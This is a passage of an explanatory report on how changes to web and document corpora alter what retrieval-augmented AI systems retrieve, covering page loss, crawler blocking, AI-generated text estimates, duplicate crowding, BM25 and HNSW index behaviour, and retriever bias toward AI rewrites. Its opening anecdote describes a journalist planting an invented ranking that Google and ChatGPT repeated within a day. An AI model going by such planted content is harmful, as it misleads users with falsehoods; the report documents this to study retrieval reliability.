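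Thomas Germain, a technology reporter at the BBC, found a similar delay for new pages in a February 2026 test. He used a personal website with little traffic to publish an invented ranking of technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. Google and ChatGPT were repeating it within 24 hours, he told Pierre-Louis in *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. The test involved only one page, on a subject that hardly anyone else had written about, but it shows that a small website can affect answers within a day.

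Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a rival article that ranked her first, but the AI system she asked still named Germain as champion. Germain suspected that he stayed ahead because the BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, although the BBC article said it was false. If he is right, coverage that debunked the claim may have helped keep it in the answers.

### Pages that vanish and pages that block crawlers

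Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (2024) found that 38% of web pages that existed in 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. In most cases, the website still worked but the individual page was gone. The study period ended before AI search services became common, so it gives a historical rate of loss rather than a current one. The study also didn't count pages that stayed online with different text.

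When a page disappears, an AI search service may keep using an old copy for a while and then answer from the pages that remain. These can include copies of the lost page, later articles that summarise it and, increasingly, pages written by AI. The answer may stay the same even though nobody can check the original source.

Publishers have two main ways to keep AI systems away from a page that people can still read. They can list unwelcome crawlers in a public file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore, or they can set their server to refuse the crawlers' requests. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for roughly a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on sites new to its network, though site owners can choose to allow them. Many owners never change such settings, so one company's decision can affect a great many pages at once.

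The effect on answers depends on which crawler a publisher blocks. OpenAI, for example, uses one crawler to collect training text and another to find pages for ChatGPT's search results, so a publisher who blocks only the first can still appear in ChatGPT's search answers. Google's ordinary search crawler also supplies its AI Overviews, so the UK competition regulator's decision on separate controls matters to publishers who want to stay in the ordinary results.

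A service may keep its old copies of blocked pages, as it may with a company folder that the indexer can no longer read. If a newspaper blocks a crawler in June and corrects an article in July, the service may still repeat the uncorrected version unless it has removed its copy. Other websites may also have quoted the article, and the crawler can still read those.

The refused downloads in FreshCache-Bench suggest that blocking can affect some kinds of questions more than others. Live scoreboards change quickly and often refuse automated visitors. A service that can't read them has to use a licensed data feed or pages that are updated more slowly, such as match reports. Crawling the open web more often would not help much with such questions.

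### When a search interface closes

Many companies that build AI products rent access to another company's index of the web instead of crawling the web themselves. They search the index through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another and receive results. These companies can lose access to the whole index at once, even if no page has changed.

Microsoft retired its public Bing Search APIs on 11 August 2025. It had announced the retirement on 12 May, giving developers three months to switch (PPC Land, 2025). Windows Report's *Microsoft will retire Bing Search APIs on August 11, 2026*, whose headline gives the wrong year, cites a Wired report that DuckDuckGo and other large customers would keep their access.

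Microsoft directed developers to Grounding with Bing Search, a service that supplies current web information to AI agents built on its Azure platform. It costs 40% to 483% more than the old APIs, according to a PPC Land headline. The old APIs returned search results that developers could store and inspect. With the replacement, neither developers nor users can see the raw retrieved content, according to a developer's post quoted by Neowin. A developer can then see that an answer has changed, but not which passages the model was given for either version.

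A developer who moved to another search company's API instead would have changed the corpus, the index and the ranking rules all at once. Even if the language model and the prompt stayed the same, it would be hard to tell which of these changes had altered an answer. During the three-month notice period, a developer could send the same questions through the old and new search services on the same day and count how many answers differed. After 11 August, most customers could compare the two only if they had saved the old results.

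## How much AI-generated text the web and AI citations contain

AI writing tools change the corpus mainly by adding to it, because a website owner can now publish thousands of articles at little cost. Researchers have measured the AI-generated share of all web pages, of newly published pages, of search results and of the pages that AI systems cite, and these shares can differ widely. The share is lower among all pages than among new ones because the web still holds many pages from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The shares in search results and AI citations can differ from both because search engines show a small selection of pages and AI systems cite an even smaller one.

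The best current estimates of AI-generated text are about 24% of all pages in August 2026, about 35% of new English-language pages in mid-2025, at least 14% of the websites in one set of Bing results from 2025, and at least 16% of the pages that four AI search services cited. The studies used different questions, dates and definitions, so comparing these numbers can't show whether search engines favour AI-generated text. All the estimates also depend on software that makes mistakes.

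### How detectors work and how they err

A detector estimates from the wording alone whether a language model wrote a text. Some detectors learn from labelled examples. The detector company Pangram trained its free model, Open Pangram, on human, AI-edited and AI-generated texts. Others measure how predictable a text is. Binoculars, for example, measures how unpredictable a text is to one language model, then divides this by how unpredictable a second, similar model's predictions are to the first. A low ratio suggests AI authorship, because models tend to choose words that other models predict. Famous human texts can also score low, because models have memorised them. *DeGenTWeb* (He and Govindan, 2026) reports that its Binoculars-based method wrongly flagged a website that hosts the Bible.

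Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pages are AI-generated, and that a detector catches 90% of AI-generated pages but also flags 1% of human ones. It flags 90 of the 100 AI-generated pages and 9 of the 900 human pages. The flagged share is 9.9%, very close to the true 10%, but only because the 9 false alarms nearly cancel out the 10 misses. One flag in eleven is wrong. The same detector does much worse when AI-generated text is rare:

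| True AI-generated share | Share of pages flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9% | 52% |
| 10% | 9.9% | 9% |
| 35% | 32.2% | 2% |

If researchers know the detector's error rates, they can correct for them. Write *q* for the share of pages flagged, *f* for the false-positive rate and *d* for the detection rate. The true share *s* is then

$$s = \frac{q - f}{d - f}$$

In the example, this gives (0.099 − 0.01)/(0.9 − 0.01) = 0.10.

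An AI-text detector's error rates on real web pages can differ greatly from those on test texts. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) set the detector Open Pangram to flag 1% of human-written test texts as AI-generated. They then ran it on web pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI-generated text online. It flagged 4.5% of the pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. It also detected only 72% of the AI-generated texts in an English test set and 36% in a multilingual one.

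Text from newer language models is harder to detect. A Binoculars-based method by He and Govindan missed only about 2% of AI-generated websites in its original tests. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, the method missed all 67 sites the researchers made with the new version. Pangram's paid detector correctly classified 660 Wix blog posts and 660 human-written pages from 2014, but using it on 100,000 websites would cost over $100,000, compared with about $300 for the Binoculars-based method.

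Large studies that use free detectors may therefore increasingly undercount AI-generated text. In He and Govindan's data, the share of newly archived websites with mostly AI-generated text rose to 25.0% in the first half of 2025, then fell to 20.9% by early 2026. They suspect their method missed text from newer models. The 20.9% figure also comes from a fairly small sample of 2,839 sites.

### All pages and new pages

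Visokay and colleagues' estimate for all pages comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of regular web snapshots. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026, keeping only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. They weighted the sample to match the whole archive and corrected for detector errors, using pages from before 2022 to estimate false alarms and labelled test texts to estimate misses.

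An estimated 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English. The non-English figure is less certain because the detector misses so much AI-generated text in other languages. Growth has sped up, from 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025 to 8.1 points a year since.

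*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center study, gives a much lower figure. It sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots, and 10% of the pages from July 2026 showed signs of AI authorship.

Both teams used the same archive and detector, so the size of the gap is surprising. Pew did not correct for misses, but doing so would raise its figure only from 10% to about 13%, assuming a false-positive rate of 1% and a detection rate of 72%. Visokay and colleagues also left out pages with little text, which made up 42% of the archive. If those pages contained no AI-generated text and made up the same share of English pages, including them would lower the English figure from 32.8% to about 19%.

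The rest of the gap probably comes from how the teams set up the detector. On pages from before ChatGPT, Pew's version flagged about 1%, compared with 4.5% of the English-only pages in the other study. A stricter setting raises fewer false alarms but misses more AI-generated text, so Pew's 10% is probably too low. The accuracy of the higher estimate depends on its error correction.

Bestvater and colleagues also found evidence of the upward trend without using detectors, by counting punctuation and words that AI models overuse. Among pages published after ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. People may have picked up some of these habits themselves, so the counts can't show what share of the text is AI-generated.

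The two studies also broadly agree on where AI-generated text is most common:

| Domain type | Bestvater and colleagues, English pages, 2026 | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 9.4% | 29.5% |
| .org | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| .edu | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| .gov | 0.8% | 5.8% |

The low Pew figures are uncertain. The .gov figure comes from 669 pages, only about five of which were flagged, and some of those may be false positives. The difference between commercial and government sites is more reliable. When Visokay and colleagues compared pages with the same mix of languages, lengths and link positions, the gap between .com and .gov narrowed only from 23.6 to 18.9 points.

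AI-generated text is also more common on websites that few others link to. Its share was 27.5% in the least-linked group, which includes many small businesses and personal sites, and 11.6% in the most-linked group, which includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive. A grounded system that mostly draws on well-known websites would therefore retrieve less AI-generated text than the overall figure suggests.

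Common Crawl can't reach pages behind logins or on sites that block its crawler. This may inflate the estimates, because reputable news websites block AI crawlers more often than websites with misinformation do, according to research cited in *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026). The same blocking can raise the AI-generated share of what an AI search service can read, even if nobody publishes another AI-generated page.

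Dolezal and colleagues, from Stanford, Imperial College London and the Internet Archive, found in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (2026) that about 35% of newly published websites contained AI-generated or AI-assisted text by mid-2025. This is the most direct estimate for new pages. According to Visokay and colleagues, Dolezal's team sampled one address per website from the Internet Archive's English-language pages and did not correct for detector error.

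Pew Research Center also found 35%, but for pages published at any time between ChatGPT's release and July 2026. According to Pew, only 10–15% of pages carry a publication date in their code. The 35% therefore comes from at most about 1,500 pages, and pages with dates may differ from the rest of the web. The match with Dolezal and colleagues' figure is partly a coincidence, since the two numbers cover different periods and kinds of page.

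The marketing firm Graphite reports that AI now generates nearly half of new English-language articles, and that this share barely changed between early 2025 and early 2026. The share among all pages can keep rising as new pages replace old ones. Suppose 200 of 1,000 pages are AI-generated. If 100 typical old pages disappear, 20 of them AI-generated, and 100 new ones arrive, 35 of them AI-generated, the total rises to 215.

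### Search results

He and Govindan classified search results by website rather than by page. Between February and August 2025, they sent Bing 10,000 queries based on the titles of wikiHow guides and collected the top 20 results for each. They then sampled 15 pages from each website to judge whether most of the site's text was AI-generated.

In a study of Bing results for how-to queries, 13.6% of the 18,169 websites that could be classified had mostly AI-generated text. The researchers call this figure a lower bound because their detector misses text from newer models. But about 41,000 other websites had too few suitable pages to classify, and if none of those had mostly AI-generated text, the share would be only 4.2%. For 43.8% of queries, at least one of the first ten results led to a website with mostly AI-generated text. Results from Google or for other kinds of question could be quite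 different.

Many of these websites put new content at old addresses. About two-thirds had a page in the Internet Archive before 2023. CGS.org, for example, once belonged to the nonprofit Center for Governmental Studies and later hosted generic blog posts on subjects from weather to tattoos. Other owners kept their sites running but switched to AI writing and published faster. Among websites already active in 2020–2022, the median site with mostly AI-generated text had 2.3 times as many new pages in the Internet Archive after ChatGPT's release as before. The ratio for other sites was 0.7.

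### Pages that AI systems cite

Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 English questions about politics, health and the environment. They took the questions from people's earlier conversations with AI systems and entered them through the services' ordinary web interfaces. The four services cited 26,266 different sources, and the researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them. Pangram's paid detector classified 3,056 of these, or 16%, as AI-generated.

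The researchers present this as a lower bound. In a test, their detector missed 31% of 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-generated. If it missed the same proportion of AI-generated pages among the citations, the true share would be about 23%. The miss rate could be lower, though, because people may have written some of the test articles.

AI-generated pages made up about 28% of Copilot's sources, 15% of Gemini's, 9% of Perplexity's and 7% of ChatGPT's. These figures are rough and probably too low, because the totals include sources the researchers could not read.

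*RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) gives much higher figures for ChatGPT. It classifies 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in January 2026 as AI-generated, and 42.7% of those cited in June. The paper is mainly about simulations of models that retrieve their own writing. Druck and Smith work for Graphite, which sells search marketing and so has a commercial interest in the subject. They also used a different detector, GPTZero, and counted pages it labelled "Mixed" as AI-generated, which can include human writing edited with AI.

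The choice of questions probably also matters a great deal. Most of Druck and Smith's questions asked for comparisons of products, businesses or places, such as the best restaurants in San Francisco. Marketers have a strong incentive to publish pages that answer such questions. In January, the AI-generated share was 41.1% for these comparisons and 20.6% for more general questions, such as how to improve one's personal branding. Even 20.6% is well above the 7% in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit, so the topics, detectors and definitions must also account for some of the difference.

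The increase between January and June may partly reflect growth in AI-generated text on the web. However, OpenAI's search update of 7 May came between the two measurements. If the update changed which pages ChatGPT retrieves, it could have altered the AI-generated share even if the web had not changed.

The AI-detection company Originality.ai estimates that 10.4% of citations in Google's AI Overviews are AI-generated (*10.4% of AI Overview Citations are AI-Generated*). The share in Google's ordinary results may be a poor guide to what the overviews cite. In *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026) studied queries on subjects that can affect people's money or wellbeing. They found that AI Overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones even after accounting for search rank, mainly because of cited pages that were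 not among the retrieved results.

### What "AI-generated" leaves open

The studies define "AI-generated" differently. Visokay and colleagues count pages that a person wrote and a model then revised, while He and Govindan try to exclude them. Allaham and Diakopoulos's detector flagged some pages from PubMed Central, the US government's archive of medical papers. Detectors don't check facts, so a sound paper whose English a scientist polished with a model could be put in the same category as mass-produced, unchecked articles.

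Some of the AI-generated text clearly had little human oversight. He and Govindan found 18 websites that shared one advertising account and together held over 290,000 posts. Each site credited all its articles to a single invented author. On another website, every car-maintenance guide published after ChatGPT's release began with a stray piece of formatting code that almost certainly came from a model's output. An editor would have removed it. These examples are evidence of carelessness, but they don't show how often the articles were wrong.

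Dolezal and colleagues found no rise in verifiably false claims as AI-generated text spread. AI-generated pages may still be unreliable, because a page can mislead readers through omissions or outdated advice without making a verifiably false claim. Human-written pages can also be wrong, as with Thomas Germain's invented hot dog ranking.

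## Why adding or removing other documents changes what is retrieved

Adding new pages can push an old page out of an answer even if nobody has edited the old page. The system retrieves only the k highest-ranked passages, so a passage drops out once k others rank above it.

Suppose k is five, and HR's email announcing the new ten-day carry-over rule ranks fifth for an employee's question, below four copies of the old policy. The model receives both rules and may detect the conflict. Then someone pastes the old policy into a welcome pack for new staff. The new copy matches the question as well as the others, so the email drops to sixth and the model receives five passages that all give the old rule. Deleting any one of the copies would return the email to fifth.

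If the existing passages keep their order, a passage at rank *r* leaves the top *k* once *k* − *r* + 1 new passages rank above it. When *k* is 5, it takes one new passage to displace the email, which ranks fifth, and five to displace the passage ranked first. Deleting a top-*k* passage lets in the one ranked *k* + 1, even if it is irrelevant. If the company deleted every page about carry-over, a retriever that always returns five passages would return five on other subjects, such as parental leave.

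A larger corpus also contains more passages that could outrank the right one by chance. If a random passage has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring higher, an average of 0.1 passages will outrank the right one in a corpus of 10,000. In a corpus of a million, the average is ten, enough to push the right passage out of the top eight. *The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (2020) showed that embedding search is more likely to return false matches as the index grows, and that these can include random strings of letters. In *As We May Search* (2026), the quality score of embedding search fell from 0.990 to 0.910 as a collection grew from 1,000 to 100,000 documents.

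### Near-duplicates that crowd out other sources

Similar documents tend to rank close together, so a group of them can fill the top-k. *Finding the Right Balance* (Brouillette, Kagabo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a benchmark based on Wikipedia, in which one question needs two articles, "1925 Birthday Honours" and "George V". Embedding search returned the 1925 article first, followed by the Birthday Honours articles for 1915, 1924, 1926 and 1927, so "George V" was not in the top five.

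The team then measured crowding directly. For each question, they took a pool of about 100 candidate passages, including the two needed ones where possible, and added copies with the sentences reordered. They kept the pool size constant and selected the five passages closest to the question. The last column counts only needed passages that were in the pool.

| Copies added per 100 passages | Near-identical pairs in the pool | Needed passages found in the first five |
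|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 76.9% |
| 10 | 0.30% | 71.4% |
| 15 | 0.54% | 62.1% |
| 25 | 1.2% | 54.5% |
| 100 | 14.7% | 52.7% |

A system that always found only one of the two needed passages would score 50%, so in the last rows copies of one had usually crowded out the other. This took little duplication, since 0.30% of the 4,950 possible pairs in a pool of 100 passages is about 15 pairs. With the most copies, a recent language model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 50.8% to 41.7%.

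Brouillette and colleagues deliberately made this test harsh by drawing half the copies from the needed passages. They also tested a more ordinary source of repetition, cutting documents into overlapping passages. Even when neighbouring passages shared three-quarters of their text, the proportion of needed documents found fell by at most four percentage points. Most corpora probably lie between these two cases. The company with five copies of its leave policy is closer to the harsh case, at least for questions about leave.

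An operator can easily remove exact copies by comparing hashes, but this misses reworded copies because their hashes differ. Another remedy is to choose passages one at a time and penalise any that resemble those already chosen. On the most crowded pools, the best setting of a common method of this kind found 22 points more of the needed passages than plain similarity search. On pools without copies, the same setting found about six points fewer than similarity search, because it replaced useful passages with less relevant ones. A setting tuned on a clean corpus can therefore become wrong as copies accumulate.

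### Keyword scores that depend on the whole corpus

In keyword search, new documents can also change the order of the old ones. BM25, the standard scoring rule, gives a document *D* this score for a question *Q*:

$$\text{score}(D,Q)=\sum_{t\in Q}\ln\left(\frac{N-n_t+0.5}{n_t+0.5}+1\right)\times\frac{f_{t,D}\,(k_1+1)}{f_{t,D}+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{L_D}{L_{\text{avg}}}\right)}$$

The sum runs over the words *t* in the question. The symbols mean:

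- *N* is the number of documents in the corpus, and *n*ₜ is the number that contain the word *t*.
- *f*ₜ,*D* is the number of times the word occurs in document *D*.
- *L*_D is the document's length, and *L*_avg is the average length in the corpus.
- *k*₁ controls how much repeated mentions add to the score. It has nothing to do with the k in top-k.
- *b* controls how much the rule penalises long documents.

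The logarithm is the word's weight, which is high for rare words. The fraction is the term-frequency factor, which rises with each mention but stays below *k*₁ + 1. *Evaluating Temporal Persistence Using Replicability Measures* (2023) used the common default settings of *k*₁ = 1.2 and *b* = 0.75, so the factor stays below 2.2.

Editing a document changes its own word counts and length but has only a tiny effect on the corpus totals. *N*, *n*ₜ and *L*_avg describe the whole corpus, so they can change while the document stays the same. Suppose an employee searches for "carry-over leave" in a store of 10,000 documents. Of the two search terms, document A contains only "carry-over", with a term-frequency factor of 1.0, and document B contains only "leave", with a factor of 1.8. The company then adds 990 long pages that mention "carry-over" in a shared footer and never mention "leave".

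| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Documents in the corpus | 10,000 | 10,990 |
| Documents with "carry-over" | 10 | 1,000 |
| Documents with "leave" | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Weight of "carry-over" | 6.86 | 2.40 |
| Weight of "leave" | 1.61 | 1.70 |
| Score of A | 6.86 × 1.0 = 6.86 | 2.40 × 1.0 = 2.40 |
| Score of B | 1.61 × 1.8 = 2.90 | 1.70 × 1.8 = 3.07 |

B now ranks above A, although neither document has changed. The example keeps the term-frequency factors fixed, but in practice the long pages would also raise the average document length and so increase both factors slightly. If A has average length and the new pages are twice as long, A's factor rises only to about 1.04, which is not enough to restore its lead.

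A may also fall by much more than one place. Before the change, a document that matched only "leave" could score at most 1.61 × 2.2, or about 3.5, which was too low to beat A. After the change, such a document outranks A if its factor is above 1.41, and a document of average length reaches that with three mentions of "leave". Dozens of the 2,000 documents with that word could now rank above A. The footer pages themselves score below A because they are long and mention "carry-over" only once, so someone who inspects the new top-k might see none of the pages that caused the change.

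One new document barely affects the weights in a corpus of this size. Large jumps happen only when many documents are added or changed at once, such as when a website gets a new template or another department's files are imported. Slow drift is normal, though. *How UMass-FSD Inadvertently Leverages Temporal Bias* (2022) tracked a closely related weight over a million English tweets in order of posting and found that its average rose continuously. Most words appear in only a few tweets, so the total number of tweets grew faster than the number containing a typical word. The weight of "leave" rises in the example for the same reason.

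Deleting a document may not change the weights immediately. In Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine, the count of documents containing a word includes deleted ones until a background process removes them, according to a reply in the forum thread *Inconsistent Results/Doc Scores on Query*. Operators often keep several copies of an index to share the work, and each copy removes deleted documents at a different time. *Getting consistent scoring*, an older page of Elastic's documentation, warns that the same search can therefore return documents in a different order when it reaches a different copy. An operator who asks a question twice and gets different evidence may be seeing this effect rather than a change in the documents.

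Adding or removing documents makes old rankings hard to reconstruct. Searching today's index and discarding everything added since March may not show what the system retrieved in March, because the remaining documents are still scored with weights based on today's corpus. *Reproducible Hybrid Time-Travel Retrieval in Evolving Corpora* (2024) proposes storing the corpus statistics for each date so that an operator can recreate the old scores exactly.

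Adding or removing documents can also affect systems that combine keyword and embedding search, because a change in the keyword ranking can change the merged ranking even if the embedding ranking stays the same.

### Passages that an embedding index can no longer find

In embedding search, the similarity between a passage and a question depends only on those two texts. New passages can therefore push existing ones down the list, but can't change their order relative to each other. This holds for an exact search, which compares the question with every passage. Because exact search is slow for a large corpus, many systems use an approximate index, which checks only a small part of the corpus.

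The most established type is HNSW, the default in Elasticsearch and several other products, according to Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*. It stores the passages as a network, with one-way links from each passage to a limited number of similar ones. A search starts at an entry point, checks the passages it links to, and continues from whichever are closest to the question. It stops when it has followed the links from all the best candidates it is keeping. It can therefore find a passage only if a chain of links leads to it from the entry point.

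Updates can break the chains of links that a search follows to reach a passage. *Enhancing HNSW Index for Real-Time Updates* (Xiao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) describes a passage whose only incoming link comes from a second passage. When the operator deletes the second passage and the index reuses its slot for a new one, the repair procedure may not create another link to the first. The first passage is then still in the index, but no search can reach it unless searches start from it.

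To measure this, Xiao and colleagues repeatedly deleted a random 5% of a test dataset and put the same items back. After about 3,000 rounds, between 3% and 4% of the items were unreachable, and recall, the share of the true nearest items that the search finds, had fallen by about 3%. Making the search examine more candidates did not help, because no links led to the unreachable items. However, a system that updated 5% of its items each day would take more than eight years to complete 3,000 rounds.

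Losses can also appear much sooner. In *FreshDiskANN*, Singh, Subramanya and colleagues (2021) ran a similar test on a million items, using HNSW and two other index types with simple deletion rules. Recall fell steadily over 20 rounds. Each index held the same items after every round, so the loss came entirely from the links, which had become too sparse. The researchers then designed an index that keeps more links when it makes repairs, and its recall stayed near 95% over 50 rounds.

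The deletion method strongly affects what is retrieved. Yamashita, Amagata and Matsui (2025), in *How Should We Evaluate Data Deletion in Graph-Based ANN Indexes?*, compared three methods on an HNSW index of 500,000 items, replacing 100,000 of them in each round. They measured how often the true nearest item was among the first ten results.

| Method | What the index does | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
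| Marking | Keeps deleted items in the network but hides them from the results | Keeps falling; estimated to stay above 84% for only one round |
| Removal | Deletes the items and their links | Falls, then settles; lowest value 81.6% |
| Rebuilding | Builds a new network from the remaining items | Returns to the original level |

Rebuilding the index takes a lot of computation, so operators may do it only occasionally. When they rebuild it, a passage that disappeared from the results months ago can return, and an answer can change even though nobody added, edited or deleted a document that day.

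Newer methods have reduced the problem. In *MERIT*, Wu, Jin and colleagues (2026) deleted half of a million items from two recent indexes. One index's recall fell from 99.6% to 98.8%, while the other's rose slightly. These four studies mostly used numerical descriptions of image fragments, a standard test for such indexes, so the exact losses could differ for text.

A fall in recall often has little effect on a RAG system because the search usually replaces a missed passage with one that is almost as close to the question. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis found that answer quality remained stable even as recall fell from 100% to 40%. In *Toward Optimal Search and Retrieval for RAG* (2024), lowering recall to 70% reduced the share of useful documents found by only 2–3%. In *Accelerating Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024), however, answers became less accurate when the approximate search did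 less work.

These averages can hide serious failures on individual questions. If 3% of a million passages are unreachable, the system can't retrieve those 30,000 passages for any question. Most of them may have good substitutes. But if one is the only passage that explains how to claim carried-over leave, every question about that procedure will fail, with almost no effect on average recall.

### When a changed corpus makes no difference

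Displacement does no harm when the remaining passages contain the same information. Brouillette and colleagues repeated their test of added copies on SciFact, a set of scientific claims, 92% of which have only one relevant document. Search performance stayed roughly the same. Copies of that document could displace other passages, but those passages weren't needed to assess the claim.

Questions with many good sources are also fairly safe, because if one source drops out of the results, another relevant one can replace it. In TREC-COVID, a collection of questions about the pandemic, each question has 493 relevant documents on average. With these documents cut into heavily overlapping passages, plain similarity search found slightly more of the relevant documents than it did without overlap.

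Adding many documents to a corpus may have little effect if they are about something else. *From Delivery to Stateful Exploration* (2026) kept the evidence for 100 questions fixed and added random web pages, growing the corpus from about 100,000 to 800,000 documents. An AI agent that could refine its searches answered between 70% and 74% of the questions correctly at every size. With only 100 questions, the test could have missed a change of a few percentage points, but it rules out a large drop. Random pages are also much less likely to outrank the evidence than new pages on the same subject.

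Turnover in a real web collection can be large too. *Counterfactual Query Rewriting to Use Historical Relevance Feedback* (2025) describes LongEval, a set of web search snapshots in which 2.6 million documents appeared and 1.7 million disappeared, though the collection never held more than about 2.5 million at once. *Evaluation of Temporal Change in IR Test Collections* (2024) still found only minor changes in search performance over the months LongEval covered, and stronger changes in a collection that simulated decades of change.

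Passages that support the same answer are not always interchangeable. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked fairly small language models about invented events, so that the models had to rely on the documents. Extra copies or paraphrases of one document did not significantly improve the answers. Documents of different kinds, such as a news report and a blog post, improved correctness by 17–47%, even though they all supported the same answer. Replacing one paraphrase with another is therefore unlikely to matter much, but near-copies that displace an independent account can make the answer worse even when all the sources agree.

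## Whether rankers favour AI-generated text

A new page displaces an old one only if the ranker scores it higher. If rankers scored AI-generated text above human text with the same meaning, AI-generated pages would take a disproportionate share of places in the top-k, even when they added nothing new. Researchers call such a preference, in either direction, source bias. Many embedding retrievers do score AI-generated text slightly higher, but this depends on their training, and some score human text higher.

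### The paired-document test

AI-generated pages usually differ from human ones in content as well as style, so they may rank highly only because they answer the question well. In *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by comparing human-written and AI-generated versions of the same text. Later studies have mostly kept their design.

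The team had Llama 2 rewrite every text in two human-written collections, SciFact (5,183 scientific abstracts) and NQ320K (109,739 Wikipedia passages), with the prompt "Please rewrite the following text". ChatGPT also rewrote SciFact. The team treated each rewrite as relevant to the same questions as its original, because a rewrite should keep the meaning. They then put both versions into one corpus and checked which ranked higher.

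The rewrites were not much easier to find when they were the only texts in the corpus. Contriever, a widely used embedding retriever, ranked a relevant passage first for 54.0% of SciFact questions when it searched the human texts and 55.7% when it searched the rewrites. On NQ320K the figures were 58.2% and 57.1%. The preference appeared when both versions were in the same corpus. Xion and Nejdl (2026) later repeated the test in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*. The table gives their results, except the figures for BERM, which they copied from the original study.

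| Retriever | SciFact: relevant human text first | SciFact: its AI rewrite first | NQ320K: relevant human text first | NQ320K: its AI rewrite first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANCE | 15.3% | 24.7% | 22.2% | 29.1% |
| BERM | 16.3% | 23.7% | 18.6% | 31.6% |
| TAS-B | 20.0% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 27.6% |
| Contriever | 24.0% | 31.0% | 25.9% | 32.5% |

ANCE ranked a relevant text first for 40% of SciFact questions, and in 62% of those cases that text was the AI version. The gap between AI and human versions was smaller across the first five results, probably because the two versions of a passage tend to rank close together. A system that passes five or eight passages to the model would then often include both, and the preference for AI text would matter mainly for passages near the cut-off.

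Dai and colleagues found a stronger preference for AI-generated text in the separate rankers that some systems run after the first search. They suggested that AI text has a more focused meaning with less noise, and that its wording is easier for the retriever's language model to predict.

### The perplexity explanation

Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model. If the model gives the *i*-th of *n* words the probability *p*ᵢ, the perplexity is

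$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p_i\right)$$

A text has a perplexity of 10 if a language model gives every word a probability of one in ten. AI-generated text usually has lower perplexity than human text. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (Huang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) compared human passages with Llama 2 rewrites and found that the rewrites had lower average perplexity in all 12 collections tested. In one collection of web passages, the averages were 15.0 for the human text and 11.1 for the rewrites.

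In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) argued that low perplexity causes source bias. They had a model rewrite the same documents at several settings of temperature, which controls how random the word choice is. Lower temperatures produced text with lower perplexity, and ANCE gave that text higher relevance scores. The correlation between average perplexity and average score was below −0.8 on all three test sets.

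The causal effect was estimated for six retrievers on three test sets. Ten of the 18 estimates were statistically significant in the expected direction. On SCIDOCS, a set of scientific papers, only one of the six was.

Neither test separates perplexity from the other features of AI text. Changing the temperature alters word choice in many ways at once. The causal estimate essentially divides the average difference in relevance score between AI and human versions by their average difference in perplexity. This works only if AI authorship affects the score through perplexity alone. If retrievers also responded to more specific vocabulary, for example, the method would attribute that effect to perplexity too.

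Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the effect. Developers usually build retrievers from language models trained to predict hidden words. Under simplifying assumptions, changes that make a document easier to predict also raise its relevance score. If that were the main cause, the preference should be present before a retriever learns from examples of relevant passages.

### The effect of training data

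Xion and Nejdl tested that prediction. The retrievers in the original experiment had all been fine-tuned, or trained further, on MS MARCO, a large Microsoft collection of search questions with passages that people marked as relevant. Xion and Nejdl therefore compared four retrievers before fine-tuning with versions fine-tuned on different texts.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which the AI version came first, out of all cases where a relevant text came first, calculated from the team's results. A share of 50% means no preference. For the last two columns, the team fine-tuned each retriever on either the human passages or their AI rewrites, taken from the same collection they then tested it on.

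| Retriever and test set | Before fine-tuning | After MS MARCO | After human passages | After AI rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever, SciFact | 45% | 56% | 54% | 64% |
| Contriever, NQ320K | 45% | 56% | 26% | 62% |
| E5, SciFact | 79% | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| E5, NQ320K | 37% | 54% | 39% | 51% |
| AugTriever TQGen+, SciFact | 53% | 69% | 46% | 56% |
| AugTriever TQGen+, NQ320K | 74% | 48% | 38% | 46% |
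| AugTriever All, SciFact | 48% | 68% | 53% | 64% |
| AugTriever All, NQ320K | 73% | 51% | 42% | 51% |

Before fine-tuning, E5 strongly favoured the AI versions on SciFact and the human versions on NQ320K (first column), which is hard to reconcile with a built-in preference for AI text.

Xion and Nejdl conclude that training on MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards AI text, but their figures only partly support this. After training, the AI version had the larger share in seven of eight rows, though in three rows its share had fallen from an even higher level.

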